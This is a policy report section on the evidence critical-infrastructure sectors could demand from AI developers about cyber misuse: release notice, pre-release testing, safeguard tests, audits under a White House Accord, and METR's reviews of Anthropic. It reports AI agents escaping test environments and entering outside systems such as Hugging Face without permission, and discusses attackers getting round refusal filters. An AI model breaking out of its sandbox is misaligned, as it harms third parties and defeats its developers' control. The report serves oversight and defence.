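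After an attack, a victim could try to sue the developer for negligence. It would have to find out which model the attackers used, which may be impossible if they ran it on their own machines. It would also have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to a stranger, and that better safeguards would have prevented the loss even though the attackers could have switched to another model. The claim would be simpler if the developer's own agent had broken in during a test, as happened at Hugging Face, because the victim would know whom to sue and the harm would not depend on a third party's crime.

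## What further assurance could the sectors demand, and would it work?

A port attacked with an AI model from a developer it has no contract with gets little help from the law, but it can still ask the developer for evidence. Developers would find it harder to ignore a joint request from all of Europe's airports, or one from a clearing house backed by its supervisor, than one from a single port. Central bankers, AI companies and the White House have already suggested several kinds of evidence that such a request could cover.

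A good request starts with a claim that could be checked and found false, such as "Outside experts spent 100 hours trying to get a working exploit from this model and failed." "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague to check. The firms also need to know who could check the claim, what that would cost, and how the evidence could mislead them. Named sources proposed some of the options, while others are inferences from gaps in current practice.

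### Notice and testing before release

The easiest assurance to demand is notice, perhaps 30 days ahead, of when a developer plans to release a model that clearly beats earlier ones at cyber tasks. No authority appears to have proposed such a duty. The idea is an inference from the argument by Aldasoro and colleagues that defenders should get frontier models before attackers do. Anyone could check the promise by comparing the notice date with the release date, and the developer would give up little except some secrecy. The recipients would have to stop their staff from trading on the news, since the announcement of Mythos Preview moved the share prices of several security companies. But organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a critical flaw in 2025, so in 30 days a bank could finish its most urgent patches but not clear a backlog.

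A bank also can't tell from a date what the model can do. In a speech in London on 14 July, Andrew Bailey called frontier AI a major threat to the security of IT systems and therefore to financial stability. According to Crisanto and colleagues, he wanted stronger international coordination on testing models before release and on recovering from attacks. Ten months earlier, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, had asked for much less. It encouraged authorities to work with AI developers, but its questions for financial firms covered only the firms' own controls.

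Governments already test some models under voluntary national arrangements. In May the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials want to understand the security implications before the models reach the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The executive order behind Gold Eagle also left testing voluntary and did not require developers to get a licence or government clearance. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 shortly before its open-weight release, so testing can include Chinese developers too. Banks and ports take no part in these tests. An international version would need governments to agree on who runs the tests, who sees the results and whether a bad result can delay a release. That will be difficult while they are competing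 over AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues also suggest encouraging operators of systemic infrastructures to take part in testing new models before release, but they mention this only briefly and leave the details open. A clearing house could, for example, build a copy of its systems without any real customer data. A government institute could then let the unreleased model, with its safeguards off, attack the copy. The clearing house would learn much more about its own risk from this test than from a score on a general benchmark.

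The institute would have to run the test many times. If the model failed all ten of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Sixty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, and at that price sixty runs would cost about $10,000. Building the copy would cost more than running the tests, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

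Even a well-run test could mislead the clearing house. The copy might leave out a forgotten server that a real intruder would use to get in. The model might also improve after the test, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's tests. If only the largest operators took part, smaller firms would fall further behind unless someone passed on the lessons.

### Evidence that safeguards stop misuse

Most of the published figures on safeguards come from the developers, including OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and 90% after 26. These estimates are rough because real attempts are not independent. The developer may ban the account, and the attacker learns from each refusal.

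A better measure is how many hours skilled testers need to get a working exploit from the public version of a model, and whether the developer detects them before they succeed. A government institute, or a company that the developer neither chooses nor pays, could check this. The closest example is from June, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. The public knows the centre's favourable verdict mainly through Anthropic, and the test took place only because of a dispute with the government.

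In November, Anthropic said Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests than the previous version. Independent testers could also check whether the new version lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. They could give both versions the same requests of each kind and report how many got through. Experts would have to repeat the test after every major change to the filters, and the result could become worthless as soon as somebody found a new way round them. Because a detailed report would help attackers, the testers should publish how much effort they needed to get round the filters but keep the method secret.

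The sectors could also ask for proof that the identity checks OpenAI and Anthropic already carry out on users of their less restricted models work. An auditor could submit false applications and count how many are approved, though neither company appears to have proposed this. Banks are familiar with the problem because they have to check their own customers' identities. Stricter checks would not stop a criminal who stole an approved user's account, and they would delay some legitimate defenders and require the developer to hold more personal data.

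### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

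- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

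The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first board committee review by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A developer could therefore meet every deadline without having been audited.

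The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

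The scope of the audits matters most to banks and infrastructure operators. The September text covers cyber security risks in general. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is narrower and calls for controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits an agent that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did when it entered Hugging Face, but fits less well when a criminal persuades a model to attack a bank, because the model is then doing what its user asked. An auditor could approve a developer's precautions against escapes without testing how well the developer prevents criminal misuse. The sectors have until the end of January to ask that the minimum standards cover misuse.

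### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators from the nonprofit METR were getting much the same access as the company's own staff. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators need to be expert and independent, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

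METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on the review, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Six reviews of this size, one for each company in the Accord, would take about 165 person-weeks. Large banks could easily afford that, but few people have the necessary skills.

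METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not whether criminals can misuse its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and different ways of analysing the main benchmark gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the rate has doubled, the test results a bank relies on go out of date in about half the time.

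Internal access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

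This difference affected a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A claim that a model falls below some threshold for dangerous cyber skills could mislead a bank in the same way. The bank should ask for the estimate and its range, as well as which side of the threshold the model is on.

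In May, METR (2026) also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, judging that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of model use. The survey's sample size and the framing of its questions meant that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's disagreement is a good sign for outside review, which is of little use if the reviewer never objects.

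Readers of the November assessment could see only part of the evidence, however. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table helps, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read that evidence differently, and outsiders can't check whether that is so.

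Financial supervisors already keep banks' secrets, so a developer might let a supervisor read the full evidence and confirm that the published summary is fair. This is an inference from METR's experience, and no developer is known to have agreed to such an arrangement. The supervisor would also need staff who could understand the evidence.

### Warnings after something goes wrong

Operators could also ask to hear about serious flaws in their software before the public does. Aldasoro and colleagues want information-sharing that is faster, more reciprocal and better protected by law, with secure channels. Extending this to embargoed warnings for banks, ports and power companies is an inference. The claim would be that each affected operator received a usable instruction before the flaw became public. A sector body could check this by comparing the date of each warning with the date of public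 disclosure, using Anthropic's public ledger as one source. The main costs are a secure channel and staff to run it. The most obvious danger is a leak, but the warnings might also reach only large firms.

Developers should find it easier to promise prompt notice when a model under test reaches someone else's systems. Mascellino reports that by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The sectors could demand that every developer adopt OpenAI's new rule on notifying victims, with a fixed time limit such as 24 hours, though this proposal is this report's own inference. The Accord's four layers are meant to prevent such incidents and get problems fixed, but they do not include notifying the victim.

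The victim can check part of such a notice against its own logs, and an outside investigator can check the rest. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Giving notice adds little work because the developer has to investigate anyway. The promise doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the escape, so the sectors should also ask how the developer monitors its tests.

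### Exercises with current models

Firms can learn a lot without help from the developers of the attackers' models. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend updating cyber exercises to include compromised outside software and much faster attackers. Firms could extend this advice by using a current AI model as the attacker. Several banks could connect test systems, have their security teams defend them, and see whether payments continued.

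The organisers of an exercise would learn how a model performs against human defenders, whom AISI's simulated networks lack. The authorities could check whether the sector kept its critical services running. Most of the cost would be staff time. The results could be misleading if the organisers warned the defenders in advance or used last year's model. Ports and power companies would need test equipment, because nobody should let an AI agent attack a working crane or turbine. Crane and turbine manufacturers often have such equipment, so they would be natural partners.

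### The options compared

| Option | Origin | Claim | Who could check | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of releases | Inference from BIS staff's advice | Sector bodies knew the date 30 days ahead | Anyone | Lost secrecy | Too short for large repairs |
| Testing by systemic operators | BIS staff | The model can or can't break into a copy of the operator's systems | Operator and a government institute | Building the copy | Copy differs from the real systems |
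| Safeguard tests | Partly the Accord | Experts need at least a stated number of hours to misuse the model | Independent testers | Expert time after each change | Someone finds a new way round |
| Audit of developers | Accord; Anthropic | Controls work as described | Auditor with internal access | Months of scarce experts' time | Narrow scope, redaction, dependence on the developer |
| Embargoed flaw warnings | Inference from BIS staff's advice | Operators could act before publication | Sector body | Secure channel and staff | Leaks; small firms left out |
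| Notice of escaped models | OpenAI for its own models; a general rule is an inference | Victims hear within 24 hours | Victim and outside investigator | Low | Developer doesn't notice |
| Identity checks | OpenAI and Anthropic; false applications are an inference | Only genuine defenders get relaxed safeguards | Auditor using false applications | Delays and privacy | Stolen accounts |
| Exercises with current models | Partly BIS staff; a live AI attacker is an inference | Critical services survive attacks at current speeds | Authorities | Staff time and test systems | Unrealistic scenario |

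Notice of escaped models does best on these tests because it is cheap and the victim can check it. Audits could reveal the most, but they cost more and are easier for a developer to influence. The sectors can start exercises without a developer's permission.

### Four objections

AI developers' promises do not bind someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so identity checks and safeguard tests become much less valuable once strong open-weight models circulate. But the leading closed models are usually several months ahead, and evidence about their safeguards is useful during that time. Firms can also use tests of closed models to predict what open-weight ones will probably be able to do later. Exercises and flaw warnings help whichever model the attacker uses. The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

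Audits may give false comfort as well. A board might see that a developer has passed an audit and postpone its own repairs. Requiring every auditor to state what they could examine and what they had to leave out would reduce this danger. Two of METR's reviews show why. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the team behind the heavily redacted November assessment studied the company from inside. A bank that only counted redactions would trust the October review more, even though its reviewers had less access. Some of the danger remains even when auditors state their scope, because boards rarely read that section and the Accord lets each company hire its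 own auditor.

A leaked release date does little harm, because attackers would have heard about the model within weeks anyway. Word of Mythos leaked before its announcement. A leaked flaw is far more dangerous, so sector bodies should share release dates widely but send flaw warnings to few people.

New duties could also slow defenders down. If a model has to wait for tests and audits, banks get it later, while attackers keep using the tools they have. The June export directive, a badly designed control, had this effect. The remedy is to delay only the general release and let vetted defenders start earlier. According to Crisanto and colleagues, OpenAI itself recommends combining tests before release with gradual deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause. A long list of reporting duties would still take up the time of the engineers who fix flaws, so the sectors should ask only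 for a few things that they will use.

### A request from a clearing house

This example uses a clearing house that asks the six companies in the Accord for evidence, with its supervisor's support. Nobody could quickly replace the clearing house if it failed, so it has good reason to want tests on its own systems. It can't force the developers to answer, so the last column contains only steps it can take alone or with its supervisor.

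| Evidence sought | How often | Verifier | Action if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date of any model that clearly beats earlier ones on agreed cyber tests, 30 days ahead | Each such release | Supervisor, which records the dates | Postpone non-urgent system changes at release and add night staff for two weeks |
| Results and logs of 60 attacks on a copy of its margin and settlement systems, with safeguards off | Each such release, before it becomes public | AISI or a similar institute | Assume that an attack would succeed, and test the copy as soon as it can get access to the model |
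| Hours that experts needed to get a working exploit from the public version, with a list of anything redacted | Every six months and after major changes to the filters | Testers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Assume in its planning that the safeguards cause attackers no delay |
| Notice that a model under test has reached its systems | Within 24 hours of discovery, plus a signed statement each quarter even if nothing happened | Its own security team, then an outside investigator if the accounts differ | Search its own logs and ask the supervisor to raise the matter with the developer's board |

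The quarterly statement addresses the ambiguity of receiving no incident notice, which can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. A developer also takes a bigger risk by signing a false statement than by staying quiet.

### A request from an airport group

An association of 50 airports would have different priorities. Most of its members have no specialists who could interpret a test of an AI model, and the software they worry about belongs to a few suppliers of check-in and baggage systems. In its May letter, ACI EUROPE already asked suppliers to use Mythos-class tools where possible, but it didn't say how anyone would check. The group could make this a contract condition at the next renewal, and make only one request of the AI developers.

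| Evidence sought | How often | Verifier | Action if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From suppliers: number of serious flaws found, fixed and still open after a Mythos-class model searched the current code | Every quarter | An auditor shared by the group, who inspects the supplier's records | Restrict the supplier's remote access and count the failure against it at renewal |
| From suppliers: a warning that names the product and the action needed, without technical details | A few days before each critical patch | Aviation's information-sharing centre, which records when warnings arrive | Complain to the national cyber agency and isolate the product until the airport has installed the patch |
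| From suppliers and airports: time needed to restore shared check-in, and passengers handled by hand in the meantime | A yearly exercise based on the latest attack speeds | Staff from another airport | Agree with airlines in advance which flights to cancel during an outage |
| From AI developers: whether a model under test has reached an airport's systems | Within 24 hours of discovery, plus a signed statement each quarter | The national cyber agency | Publish the names of the developers that did not reply |

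The supplier's count leaves out the details of each flaw, so a leak would do little damage. The shared auditor is needed because a supplier could otherwise report a low number after a careless search. If the auditor spent five working days a year at each of ten suppliers, the work would take 50 days, and each of the 50 airports would pay for one day.
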